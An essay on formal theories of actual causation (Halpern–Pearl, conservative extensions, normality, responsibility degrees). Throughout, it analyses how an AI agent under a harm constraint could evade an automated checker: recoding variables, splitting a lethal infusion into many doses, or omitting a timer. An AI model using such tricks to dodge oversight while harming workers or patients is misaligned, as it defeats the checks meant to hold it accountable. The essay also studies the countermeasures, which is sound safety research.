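Suppose the homeowner pushes gently and the alarm wakes a sick neighbour. In a model with a separate value for a gentle push, the push is a but-for cause. The two-valued model records it as P = 0. A modeller who still wants an equation for the alarm, and who looks only at what happened that evening, will write that the alarm sounds at P = 0. It also sounds at P = 1, so P makes no difference to the alarm, and the checker does not count the push as a cause.

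The agent can do the same with a valve variable that has the values "fully open" and "not fully open". It opens the valve halfway and the worker is poisoned, but according to the model he would have been poisoned at either value. These values cover every position of the valve, unlike a range from which the agent has deleted "shut". An inspector may object that shutting the valve also sets the variable to "not fully open", and then nobody is harmed. The agent can answer that by this value it means the half-open position the valve was in. They disagree about which actions count as setting the variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) makes causal claims relative to an explicit interpretation, which specifies those actions. Under one such interpretation, the paper argues, it is wrong to say either that total cholesterol causes heart disease or that heart disease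 causes total cholesterol, although the two are correlated. A checker would need such an interpretation as well as the agent's equations.

The harm can also be described coarsely or finely. Halpern and Pearl consider a bottle variable with three values: intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, and shattered by Billy's. Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle's being shattered by her rock, and Billy's is not. They say this "borders on cheating", since the modeller must already know the cause to assign the value. The finer variable also doesn't help if the harm is simply that the bottle shatters, by either rock, because Billy's throw then counts as a cause under the updated definition, as it does in the three-variable model.

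### The railway switch

In the switching example, whether the engineer's act is a cause depends on which tracks the model can represent as blocked. Let F = 1 if she throws the switch, sending the train down the left track instead of the right, and let TA = 1 if the train arrives.

The simplest model adds one variable, T, for the track the train takes. The train arrives (TA = 1) on either track, so throwing the switch causes the train to go left but does not cause it to arrive. T has the same structure as the two-valued K, since each of its values guarantees the outcome and none stands for "neither". The result was absurd in the rock-throwing case but seems right here. The difference is that both children could easily stay at home, whereas a train would take neither track only if there were an accident.

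Now replace T with two variables for accidents, LB (the left track is blocked) and RB (the right track is blocked). The train arrives if the track it takes is clear:

- TA = (F ∧ ¬LB) ∨ (¬F ∧ ¬RB)

In the actual case, F = 1 and both tracks are clear. Throwing the switch is still a cause of the arrival under the updated definition, with RB = 1 as the contingency.

Under the modified definition, throwing the switch is not a cause by itself, which Halpern counts as an advantage of that definition. But it is still part of a cause. Changing F to 0 and RB to 1 together keeps the train from arriving, and neither change does so alone, so F = 1 ∧ RB = 0 satisfies all three conditions. A harm constraint has to cover parts of causes, so for its purposes the two definitions agree on this model.

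Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, uses another model of the story, with variables LT (the train goes down the left track) and RT (it goes down the right) and equations LT = F, RT = ¬F and TA = LT ∨ RT. If we hold RT at its actual value of 0 and set F to 0, the train is on neither track and does not arrive. Throwing the switch is therefore a cause under all three definitions.

| Variables for the tracks | Updated definition | Modified definition |
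|---|---|---|
| T (which track) | Not a cause | Not a cause, nor part of one |
| LB and RB (blocked or clear), both clear | A cause | Not a cause alone, but part of one |
| LT and RT (on this track or not) | A cause | A cause |

Halpern and Pearl ask whether a change in representation can turn a non-cause into a cause, and answer, "It can and it should!" On their view, the model with LT and RT represents a different situation, in which each track is a separate mechanism that can fail independently. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer LB and RB because a train cannot be on both tracks at once, so LT and RT are arguably not independent. Both sides defend their variables by citing accidents that a modeller might want to represent, and the modeller again chooses how many to include. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) argues that small additions to the story,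 such as a neutral position of the switch or a third route that never rejoins the others, require a new model or give completely different answers.

Ranking alternatives by normality removes the odd verdict when both tracks are clear, since a blocked track is less normal than a clear one. It does not help in a case that Halpern credits to Schumacher, in which both tracks are blocked and the train fails to arrive. Under the updated definition, throwing the switch is a cause of the non-arrival, because if the right track had been clear, the train would have arrived had the engineer left the switch alone. The ranking allows this comparison because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. Halpern says the modified definition solves the problem, and it does for causes that consist of a single event. But under that definition F = 1 ∧ RB = 1 is a cause of the non-arrival, so the engineer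 breaches a constraint that covers parts of causes, although she could not have saved the train. If the model puts the two obstacles in the context, she does not breach it.

### Hall's recoding

The coarse variables in the examples so far lost information, but Hall showed that a modeller can change a verdict without losing any. Halpern's simplified version of Hall's example has four variables, which we can illustrate by returning to the storeroom with a single valve. Let A = 1 if the agent opens the valve and B = 1 if the gas poisons the worker. Let D = 1 if a clerk switches on the lamp in the corridor and E = 1 if the corridor is lit. The context sets A and D, and the equations are B = A and E = D. On the morning in question, A = D = 1. The agent's act is a cause of the poisoning, and the clerk's act is a cause only of the light.

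Now replace A with X, which is 1 if A and D agree, that is, if the valve is open and the lamp on, or the valve shut and the lamp off. X and D together fix the value of A, as the four possible cases show:

| Valve (A) | Lamp (D) | Agreement (X) | Poisoning (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new model has the equations B = 1 if X = D (and 0 otherwise) and E = D, and the context sets X and D. On the morning in question, X = D = 1. If D is set to 0 while X stays at 1, B becomes 0. The clerk's act is therefore now a but-for cause of the poisoning, and so a cause under all three definitions. X = 1 is also a cause, but agreement between a valve and a lamp is not anyone's act. Because the agent's act has no variable, a checker that goes through the acts in this model will report that the clerk poisoned the worker by turning on a light.

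The verdicts differ because "changing D alone" means different things in the two models. In the original model, it means turning the lamp off while leaving the valve open, which takes us from the first row of the table to the second. In the recoded model, it means turning the lamp off while keeping the agreement, which takes us to the fourth row, where the valve is also shut.

Hall calls the result "plainly silly" and adds that it looks no less silly if one insists that causal claims are relative to a model. Halpern grants that the result is silly if the original model gives the right picture of the world, but he offers a story that the recoded model fits. Pollsters want to record whether Betty and Edward prefer the Democrats. In one version, Alice asks Betty and David asks Edward, and David's report has no effect on what is recorded for Betty. In the other version, nobody asks Betty. Xavier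 talks to Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward have the same preference, and the tabulator combines this with David's report that Edward prefers the Democrats. In this version, David's report is a cause of Betty's being recorded as a Democrat, which Halpern finds perfectly reasonable.

This is a good defence of the definition. The equations of the recoded model describe some situations, and the verdict is right in those, but the equations don't describe the storeroom. If an inspector asks the clerk to leave the lamp off on a morning when the agent opens the valve, the recoded model predicts that the worker will be safe, but he is poisoned. The corresponding test succeeds in the polling office, because if David had reported that Edward preferred the Republicans, the tabulator would have put Betty down as a Republican too.

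The agent can repair its model, however, by making X depend on the lamp, with X = 1 if UA = D, where UA is the exogenous variable that determines the valve's setting. The model then correctly predicts that if the clerk leaves the lamp off, X becomes 0 and B stays at 1. It also correctly predicts what happens when an inspector sets X by working the valve. Yet the clerk's act still counts as a cause under the modified definition, because that definition allows X to be frozen at its actual value of 1, and setting D to 0 then gives B = 0. The act is therefore also a cause under the other two definitions.

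Halpern's reply does not work against this version, since no intervention on X or D will refute it. The storeroom differs from the polling office in that the tabulator reads Carol's answer and acts on it, while the gas does not respond to whether the valve and the lamp agree. Somebody who knows how gas gets into a room can point this out, but a checker that receives only the variables, the equations and the context cannot.

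### What the ban on logically related variables leaves open

Halpern and Hitchcock's rule that the values of different variables should not correspond to logically related events seems well suited to such cases. They take it from a condition that the philosopher David Lewis put on causes. If Martha had not said "hello", she could not have said "hello" loudly, but her saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. The rule is also justified in causal models because, with separate variables for "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly", one could set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which describes something that could not happen.

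The same difficulty arises in an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), which divides a person's day into hours of work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four numbers add up to 24, so nobody can set them all to 7 or change the hours of work alone. If a person works less and exercises more, it is unclear why that should count as an intervention on exercise and not on work.

In Hall's example, the rule forbids a model that contains A, D and X together, because the values of any two determine the third. It permits a model with any two of them, since all four combinations of values are possible for each pair. The agent caused the poisoning in the model with A and D, but the clerk caused it in the model with X and D. In the model with A and X, where the context sets both variables, the agent caused the poisoning and also lit the corridor, and the clerk's act does not appear.

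The rule can even work in the agent's favour. If the checker asks it to add V1 to the model that contains only G, the agent can correctly reply that "the agent releases gas" and "somebody releases gas" are logically related, and that the rule forbids having both. The checker then has to ask for G to be removed, but the rule gives no reason to keep V1 instead of G. A modeller can avoid this problem by replacing G with a physical event, such as the presence of gas in the room. A blocked vent could keep the gas out even with the valve open, so the model can include both that variable and V1.

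One could also relax the rule. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models so that LDL, HDL and their total can all be variables, with a constraint that relates them and a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its equation. Such a model could include A, D and X together. That would let an honest modeller include the valve without giving up anything else, but it would not require the agent to include it.

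*Green and grue causal variables* starts from Peter Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. This suggests that no set is the correct one, and the article examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help in choosing between sets. A preference for simplicity would help the clerk, because the original model has two causal arrows, from A to B and from D to E, and the recoded one has at least three. But it would also favour the model with the single variable G over the one that represents the agent and its colleague separately.

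## Splitting an action and adding variables

An agent can also present one act as many small ones. Suppose it controls a hospital infusion pump and decides to give a patient a lethal amount of a drug. The pump delivers the drug in n equal doses within a few minutes, and the patient dies if he receives k or more of them. The harm constraint forbids the agent from causing a death.

### One decision as many doses

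The agent submits a model with an endogenous variable for each dose, D1 to Dn, and one for the patient's death, H. A single exogenous variable U represents its decision:

- Di = U, for every i from 1 to n
- H = 1 if D1 + … + Dn ≥ k, and 0 otherwise

Let n = 3, k = 2 and U = 1. The patient receives three doses and dies. If the pump had skipped any one of them, the other two would still have killed him, so no dose is a but-for cause.

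Under the updated definition, each dose is still a cause. For the first dose, the relevant contingency is that the pump skips the second (D2 = 0). The patient then lives if D1 = 0, because he receives only the third dose, and dies if D1 = 1, because he receives two. With D1 = 1, he also dies if D2 returns to its actual value, so requirement (b) holds. The same argument works for the other two doses.

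Under the modified definition, D2 cannot be set to 0 when testing D1 alone, because its actual value was 1. But setting both D1 and D2 to 0 leaves only one dose, and the patient lives. So the conjunction D1 = 1 ∧ D2 = 1 is a cause, as is every other pair, and each dose is part of a cause. The three doses together are not a cause, because AC3 requires a cause to be minimal and a pair is enough.

In general, the patient survives only if the pump skips at least n − k + 1 doses. Under the modified definition, every set of exactly n − k + 1 doses is therefore a cause. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.9 trillion causes, each consisting of 91 doses.

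A harm constraint still reports a breach here if it covers parts of causes or uses the updated definition, but a checker that applies only the but-for test finds no breach for any dose. Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes the same gap in hardware verification. Engineers check whether a specification covers a part of a design by altering that part and seeing whether the design then violates the specification. Suppose the specification requires the system to eventually grant every request, and the system grants one request three times. Removing any single grant leaves the specification satisfied, so the test counts none of the three as covered.

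A checker that uses the modified definition but tests only single events also finds that no single dose is a cause. This shortcut is tempting because a single event automatically satisfies AC3, the minimality condition. Halpern proves that the full test, which must also check minimality, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder.

### Degree of responsibility

Other checkers might grade causes and ignore the weak ones. The usual grade is the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern introduced in *Responsibility and Blame* to distinguish a voter in an 11–0 election from a voter in a 6–5 one. A cause has degree 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is already decisive,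 so N = 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must change sides before a given vote is decisive, so N = 5 and the degree is 1/6.

A dose is decisive when the patient receives exactly k − 1 others. The pump in fact delivers n − 1 others, so it would have to skip n − k of them. Each dose therefore has the degree

1/(n − k + 1).

With three doses, any two of which are lethal, the formula gives 1/2. With n = 100 and k = 10, it gives 1/91. It also gives the right answers for elections. An 11–0 victory has n = 11 and k = 6, which gives 1/6, and a 1001–0 victory gives 1/501, as in Chockler and Halpern. For the three grants, where one would have been enough, the formula gives 1/3, which matches Chockler's figure.

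In the next table, the patient always receives ten times the lethal amount of the drug. Only the number of doses changes.

| Doses (n) | Lethal number (k) | Doses in each cause, modified definition | Degree of responsibility of each dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 10 | 91 | 1/91 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 901 | 1/901 |

Splitting works only if the agent gives more than the lethal amount. If the amount is exactly lethal, k = n and every dose is a but-for cause with degree 1, however many there are. An agent that has planned ten necessary doses can lower the degree of each from 1 to 1/91 by adding 90 more.

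Chockler reports that computing responsibility exactly is infeasible for all but very small systems, and that ignoring causes below a threshold makes the task manageable. A harm constraint with a threshold of 1/50 would exclude all 100 doses. A program that reports only the cause with the highest degree can also miss the agent's action. In the storeroom example, the valve and the worker's presence tied at 1. If the agent instead models the opening of the valve as 100 short bursts of gas, any ten of which would be lethal, the worker's presence still has degree 1 but each burst has 1/91, so the program reports only the worker's presence.

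Adding up the degrees of the agent's doses would fix this, since the total, n/(n − k + 1), is never less than 1. But the checker would first need a record of which doses belong to the agent. The total also has no clear meaning, as it comes to 3 if there are three doses and all are necessary.

Chockler and Halpern's other measure, the degree of blame, averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. In the case of the doses, the measure assigns less blame to the agent that is more certain it is killing. If the agent knows that ten of its 100 doses are enough, its blame for each dose is 1/91. If it thinks k is equally likely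 to be 10 or 100, its blame for each is about one half, because with k = 100 every dose would be decisive.

The measure suits elections, where eleven people really do make eleven decisions. In the patient's case, the model treats one decision as if it were many separate votes, so each dose gets only a low degree of responsibility for the death. Chockler and Halpern also note that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which matter for moral questions.

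### Restoring the decision

The checker can ask for the decision as an endogenous variable A:

- A = U
- Di = A, for every i
- H = 1 if D1 + … + Dn ≥ k, and 0 otherwise

Setting A to 0 stops every dose, and the patient lives. The decision is therefore a but-for cause for every n and k, which makes it a cause under all three definitions, with degree of responsibility 1. Every set of n − k + 1 doses is still a cause under the modified definition, so all the earlier verdicts still hold in the larger model.

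The agent can make this harder by giving each dose its own exogenous variable, U1 to Un, as if it had decided about each dose separately. The equation Di = A would then contradict the agent's model in contexts where the pump delivers some doses and not others. The checker can instead use A = U1 ∨ … ∨ Un and Di = A ∧ Ui, where A is the decision to start the treatment and Ui stands for whatever else the dose requires. These equations agree with the agent's model in every context, and A is again a but-for cause.

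Whether there was one decision depends on the agent. A nurse who gives a dose each morning and considers every time whether to continue makes many decisions, and a model without A may describe her correctly. The equations for the doses and the death are the same for the nurse as for the pump.

### Refinements that leave the old claims alone

Adding A changed no claim about the doses or the death. If added variables could change such claims, a modeller could obtain almost any verdict. Halpern illustrates this with the five-variable rock-throwing model, in which Billy's throw is not a cause. He adds a variable BH1 with the equation BH1 = BT and changes the equation for the bottle to BS = SH ∨ BT ∨ BH1. Billy's throw can now break the bottle without his rock hitting it, so the throw counts as a cause. Halpern remarks that this "seems like cheating", because the new variable gives the throw a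 new way of affecting the bottle.

His definition of a conservative extension rules out such additions. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it has the same exogenous variables and contains all the endogenous variables of M. The two models must also agree on the value of each endogenous variable X of M in every context, whatever values the other endogenous variables of M are set to. The cheating model violates this condition because, with ST = 0, BT = 1, SH = 0 and BH = 0, the bottle stays whole in the five-variable model but shatters in the new one.

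The condition covers only interventions that set every old variable but one. Halpern's Lemma 4.3 shows that if the condition holds, every causal formula that uses only old variables has the same truth value in M and M′ in every context. The proof goes through the old variables in causal order. The first depends on no other old variable, so the condition guarantees that it has the same value in both models. Each later variable depends only on earlier old variables, which already agree, so its value agrees too.

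An extension is conservative only relative to the model it extends. The cheating model is a conservative extension of the three-variable model, because the bottle still shatters exactly when somebody throws. Checking only the throws and the shattering therefore gives no grounds to reject it.

The same thing can happen with the two valves. Suppose that the agent and its colleague both open their valves, and either would have been enough to poison the worker. In the model with H = V1 ∨ V2, each act is a cause under the updated definition and part of a cause under the modified definition. The agent now adds G2 (the colleague's gas poisons the worker) and G1 (the agent's gas does), with G2 = V2, G1 = V1 ∧ ¬G2 and H = G1 ∨ G2. This model has the structure of the rock-throwing story, with the agent in Billy's place, so the agent's act is no longer a cause or part of one. The colleague can swap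 the roles of the two valves in the added equations to get the same result for her own act. Both models are conservative extensions of the original. Which of them is true depends on whose gas reached the worker first, and opening and shutting the valves and noting whether he is poisoned cannot settle that.

Halpern gives a case in which even the physical facts may not settle whether something is a cause. A bulb C lights if there is a battery at A and a switch S points left (S = 0), or if there is a battery at B and the switch points right (S = 1). Both batteries are in place and the switch points right. Under the updated definition, the battery at A is a cause of the light because it would have mattered had the switch pointed left, even though it seems irrelevant. Halpern then adds one variable for each route, D = ¬S ∧ A and E = S ∧ B, with C = D ∨ E, and the battery at A is no longer a cause.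 When he instead groups the same conditions as though B were the switch, the battery at A is a cause again in the extended model.

He calls D and E "structuring" variables and concedes that the circuit may contain nothing that corresponds to them. They help a modeller state how the light came on. But anyone who adds a variable must be able to make sense of an intervention on it. For example, setting D to 0 with a battery at A and the switch to the left might mean that the connection on that side is faulty.

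Halpern proves that whenever an event is a cause under the original definition but not under the updated one, some conservative extension of the model stops it from being a cause under the original definition. In the case of the prisoner and the two guns, adding a variable for "B fires the gun that A loaded" is enough to stop A's loading from being a cause. The general construction may need a new variable for each contingency it has to eliminate, and Halpern admits that these variables can be unnatural.

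### Verdicts that alternate without end

Adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause, so adding more might turn it back. Halpern proves that under the updated definition the verdict can keep alternating forever, even if each model is a conservative extension of the one before.

His sequence starts with a model M0 that has two endogenous variables, A and B. The context sets each of them, and neither affects the other. In the context U = 1, both are 1, and A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1.

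The model M1 adds a variable X1, which is 1 in this context, and makes B equal to 0 if A and X1 are both 0. As long as X1 stays at 1, B behaves as before. But under the contingency X1 = 0, B depends on A and is 1 whenever A is 1, so A = 1 is now a cause.

The model M2 adds Y1, which copies X1. B is now 0 if A, X1 and Y1 are all 0, or if A is 1 and X1 and Y1 differ. B behaves as in M1 as long as Y1 copies X1, because the two then never differ. But A = 1 is no longer a cause. B depends on A only if X1 is set to 0 and Y1 is also 0. Under requirement (b), B must then stay at 1 when A = 1, even if only one of X1 and Y1 returns to its actual value. But in that case X1 and Y1 differ, so B becomes 0.

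The model M3 adds a variable X2, which does for M2 what X1 did for M0, and so on.

| Model | Added variable | Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1? (updated) | Is A = 1 part of a cause? (modified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | None | No | No |
| M1 | X1 | Yes | Yes |
| M2 | Y1 | No | No |
| M3 | X2 | Yes | Yes |

Halpern's theorem concerns the updated definition. The last column comes from applying the modified definition to his models. In M1, changing both A and X1 makes B = 0, but changing only one of them does not, so A = 1 is part of a cause. In M2, changing Y1 alone is enough, and so is changing X1 while Y1 is held at its actual value, so A = 1 is superfluous. A harm constraint that covers parts of causes is therefore subject to the same alternation under either definition.

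Halpern finds the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but does not think it matters much in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Verdicts should change with such knowledge. He argues that most features people discover later matter only in highly abnormal circumstances, since people would otherwise have noticed them sooner. In the sequence above, X1 matters only if it takes an abnormal value.

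### When a non-cause stays a non-cause

Halpern turns this into a theorem by using the normality ranking strictly, so that a situation can show that an event was a cause only if the situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. He assumes that no situation in which an added variable departs from its equation is as normal as the actual one. Under this assumption, a single event that is not a cause in M is not a cause in any conservative extension of M that preserves the ranking of the old situations.

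Suppose an event is not a cause in M. In any situation that shows it to be a cause in the larger model, some added variable must depart from its equation. Otherwise, one could delete the added variables and obtain a situation that shows the event to be a cause in M. The ranking excludes situations in which an added variable departs from its equation. In M1, for example, the only situation that makes A = 1 a cause has X1 = 0, although the equation sets X1 to 1.

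The guarantee is weaker for a conjunction of several events, which can change from a non-cause to a cause. But it can do so only once, so the verdict cannot go from "cause" to "not a cause" and back again.

Halpern concedes that the assumption is strong. Because the ranking of situations does not depend on the context, the assumption amounts to saying that the actual values of the added variables are the normal ones. That can favour an agent that has put the background into the context. When the cracked pipe is in the context, opening the valve is not a cause of the poisoning. A checker that adds an endogenous variable for the crack makes a conservative extension, and under the updated definition opening the valve becomes a cause, since an intact pipe would have made it decisive. If one grants the assumption, the ranking excludes the intact pipe and the agent's action is still not a cause.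 But an intact pipe is surely more normal than a cracked one, so one can reject the assumption for that variable.

### When a cause stays a cause

Under the modified definition, stability in the other direction needs no ranking. Suppose that a single event X = x is an actual cause of φ in a model M and a context u, and that M′ is a conservative extension of M. Then X = x is also a cause of φ in M′ and u. The proof checks the three conditions:

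- AC1: X = x and φ are true in M. Both formulas mention only old variables, so by Lemma 4.3 they are true in M′.
- AC2: for some set W of old variables with actual values w, and some other value x′ of X, the formula [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ is true in M. By the lemma, the variables in W have the same actual values in M′, so the definition still allows one to freeze them there. The lemma also makes the formula itself true in M′.
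- AC3: the only smaller part of a single event is the empty conjunction. It cannot satisfy AC2, because freezing variables at their actual values and changing nothing else leaves φ true.

This result follows almost entirely from a lemma in Halpern's paper on stability, though the paper does not state the result because its theorems concern the original and updated definitions. The argument fails for the updated definition because requirement (b) allows added variables, as well as old ones, to be restored to their actual values. In the five-variable rock-throwing model, restoring the added variable BH stops Billy's throw from being a cause. But-for causes remain causes under all three versions when variables are added, because the lemma preserves the but-for test.

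The result does not hold for parts of causes. In Halpern's example, a forest fire follows a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough to start it. In the simplest model, the two together are a cause under the modified definition. If one adds a variable for "the match starts the fire and there was no lightning", the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match is no longer part of any cause. The pair still satisfies AC1 and AC2, but it now fails AC3 because the lightning alone satisfies them too.

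In such cases, some or all of the events in the conjunction still form a cause. The pair satisfies AC1 and AC2 in the larger model, so if we remove as many events as possible while keeping both conditions true, what remains also satisfies AC3. Any two of the three doses are jointly a cause, including the two the agent gave. At least one of the agent's doses therefore remains a cause or part of one in any conservative extension of the model.

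A refinement can even make the agent's position worse. Suppose the doses arrive in order and the patient dies after the second. Let E stand for "the first two doses kill him" and R for "the third dose kills him":

- E = D1 ∧ D2
- R = ¬E ∧ D3 ∧ (D1 ∨ D2)
- H = E ∨ R

In the actual case, E = 1 and R = 0. If one freezes R at 0 and sets D1 to 0, the patient lives, so the first dose is a cause by itself, and the same holds for the second. The third is no longer part of a cause. With 100 doses, ten of them lethal, the corresponding model has one variable for death from the first ten doses and another for death from a later dose. Each of the first ten doses then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, up from 1/91, because the count includes only one event in the cause and one frozen variable.

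A checker that uses the modified definition can therefore accept any conservative extension proposed by an agent whose act is already a cause by itself. If the original model was correct, the added variables cannot stop the act from counting as a cause.

### Leaving out a step

Less detail can. Suppose that the storeroom has a timer that opens a second valve if the agent's valve stays shut. The worker is in the room, the agent opens its valve, and the gas poisons him. The full model has the variables A (the agent opens its valve), T (the timer opens the other) and H:

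- A = UA
- T = ¬A
- H = A ∨ T

With T frozen at its actual value of 0, setting A to 0 gives H = 0. The agent's act is a cause under the modified definition, and so under the other two. But the agent leaves out the timer and submits:

- A = UA
- H = 1

In this model the agent's act makes no difference to the poisoning, so it is not a cause, or part of one, under any of the three definitions. The equations are still correct, since the worker is poisoned even if an inspector keeps the agent's valve shut. The full model is a conservative extension of this one, so the two agree on the values of A and H under any intervention on those variables. They differ on whether A caused H because the definition of a cause also refers to the model's other variables, and the shorter model has none to hold fixed.

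Halpern's theorem about normality keeps the agent's act from counting as a cause here if its assumption holds for the timer. The only situation that shows the act to be a cause is one where the agent's valve stays shut and the timer fails to react, contrary to its equation. If the normality ranking treats that situation as less normal than the actual one, the act is not a cause even in the full model, and adding the timer does not change the verdict.

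A checker also can't just require the model to include every intermediate step. The full model has the same structure as Hall's model of the railway switch, with the agent's valve in place of the track the train takes and the timer's valve in place of the other track. Freezing the unused track at "no train" makes the engineer's act a cause of the train's arrival, which most people reject, while freezing the timer's valve at "shut" makes the agent a cause of the poisoning, which most people would accept. Because the two models have the same structure, their equations can't justify leaving out the tracks but keeping the timer.

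## The view that the modeller chooses the background and must defend the choice

Halpern and Pearl leave it to the modeller to justify leaving out the tracks and keeping the timer if the equations can't. They acknowledge that one can build two closely related models of the same events, with C a cause of E in one and not in the other. They regard this as "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the dispute to what they see as the right place, a debate about which model better represents the aspects of the world that one wants to reason about. They point out that people already have such debates in ordinary arguments and in court.

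### What the world settles and what it leaves open

The modeller chooses the variables, but not whether the equations relating them are true. Someone modelling a fire at sea level can leave oxygen out and write an equation on which the wood burns whenever it is dry and somebody lights a match. If the air on the summit of Everest is too thin for that, the equation is false there, and anyone can test this by trying to light dry wood on the summit.

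Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, address the objection that causation ought to be objective, but seems to become subjective, value-laden and vague if choices and norms affect causal verdicts. They reply that the objection confuses causal structure with actual causation, partly because the verb "cause" is used for both. Causal structure, which the equations describe, is objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. Actual causation is a more specialised notion that people use after the event to assign responsibility for an outcome. Two people can therefore agree completely about how a crash happened and still disagree about what caused it.

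The view also offers a standard for choosing variables. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an argument by Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe that judgments of actual causation usually serve to identify suitable targets for corrective intervention. A fire inspector names the match, not the air, as the cause of a fire because people can be more careful with matches. A harm constraint exists to correct the agent's acts, so someone who holds this view can reject a model that puts the valve in the context without claiming that only one set of variables is objectively correct.

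### Two lawyers and one crash

In the traffic accident that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, each expert blames something different and each answer is reasonable. The experts can leave it at that, but lawyers can't. Suppose that a crash needed both faulty brakes (F) and a drunk driver (D):

- F = UF
- D = UD
- C = F ∧ D

The driver's lawyer drops D and writes C = F ∧ UD, which makes the brakes the only cause apart from the crash itself. The brake manufacturer's lawyer drops F and writes C = UF ∧ D, which likewise leaves only the drinking. Both models predict correctly, and the model with all three variables is a conservative extension of each. In that larger model, the brakes and the drinking are both but-for causes. Neither lawyer has made a false causal claim, but each has left out the factor that would hurt their own client, which the other lawyer includes.

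Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer who blames the brakes must be able to justify his model, and that his opponent must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. They don't offer a complete list of attacks, but their examples suggest several.

One objection to a model is that it can't express a rule that everyone accepts. In an example they take from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, soldiers always obey the highest-ranking officer, a sergeant and a major both order them to march, and they march. If each officer's variable has only the values "orders them to march" and "gives no order", no equation can express the principle that the major prevails when the orders conflict, so each variable needs a third value for some other order. Another objection is that the verdict is unstable. If it kept alternating as one added variables, they think a lawyer should certainly be able to object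 to any particular model in the sequence. If it stopped changing, that would be a strong reason to accept the model where it settled.

Halpern concedes that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that "can be abused". His main advice, which he calls a heuristic and not a general recipe, is to include variables that describe the mechanism, especially where there is more than one mechanism. Following this advice would add the storeroom's timer to the model, but it would seem to add the two railway tracks as well.

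### The normality ordering

A modeller can also make something background while keeping it in the model, by declaring its alternatives abnormal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) added this device to the Halpern–Pearl definition. In one story that motivates it, an assassin changes his mind about poisoning the victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. With A = 1 for "no poison", B = 1 for "antidote" and S = 1 for "the victim survives", the equation is S = A ∨ B, which has the same form as the equation for the bottle in the three-variable model. Under the updated definition the antidote is a cause of the survival, because if there had been poison, the victim would have survived only with the antidote. Most people disagree, but a definition based only on the equations must give the same verdict for the bodyguard as for Suzy.

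The remedy uses worlds, each of which assigns a value to every endogenous variable, whether or not these values obey the equations. A normality ordering ranks the worlds. In the 2013 version it is a relation ⪰, where s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and the relation is transitive, but two worlds may be incomparable. The definition's requirement (a) then adds that the witness, the world that shows the harm failing to occur, must be at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock present this as a formal version of an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who found that people imagine undoing an event by changing something exceptional about it rather than something routine.

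The story of the 100 hospital doctors shows how the test works. In the smaller model, 99 of them went into the context. Halpern and Hitchcock now give every doctor two endogenous variables, one for whether he is assigned to Billy and one for whether he treats him. They rank the worlds by number, with 0 for the most normal:

| Worlds | How many | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is assigned and nobody treats Billy | 1 | 0 |
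| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 100 | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him | 100 | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 9,900 | 3 |

The actual world, in which Billy's doctor forgets to treat him and nobody else steps in, has rank 2. The world in which his own doctor treats him has rank 1, so it can be a witness, and the doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's illness on Tuesday. A world in which some other doctor treats him has rank 3 and can't be a witness, so the other 99 omissions are not causes.

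A modeller has to choose such ranks with care, and Halpern and Hitchcock make a mistake in their own treatment of the bodyguard. They give rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote in the coffee, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. They conclude that the antidote is not a cause because the witness, which contains poison, is less normal than the actual world. But the actual world has only antidote and the witness has only poison, so both have rank 1. A witness of equal rank passes the test, so these ranks make the antidote a cause. The 2013 ordering avoids the mistake. The actual world is more typical with respect to poison and the witness is more typical with respect to antidote, so the two are incomparable under the 2013 paper's guideline, and the witness fails the test.

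The ordering can produce very different verdicts from the same equations. While a homeowner is on holiday the weather is hot and dry, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Philosophers hold at least four positions on whether the neighbour's omission caused this. Halpern and Hitchcock say that their framework can accommodate all of them with suitable changes to the ordering. These would do it:

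| Position | A suitable ordering | Verdict on the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | Worlds in which the neighbour waters are less normal | Not a cause |
| Omissions of this kind are genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | All worlds are equally normal | A cause |
| Omissions have a secondary status (Dowe, Hall) | Watering is less normal, but the ordering only grades causes | A cause, though a worse one than the weather |
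| It depends on what the neighbour was supposed to do (McGrath) | Watering is normal if it was the neighbour's duty, and abnormal otherwise | A cause only if there was a duty |

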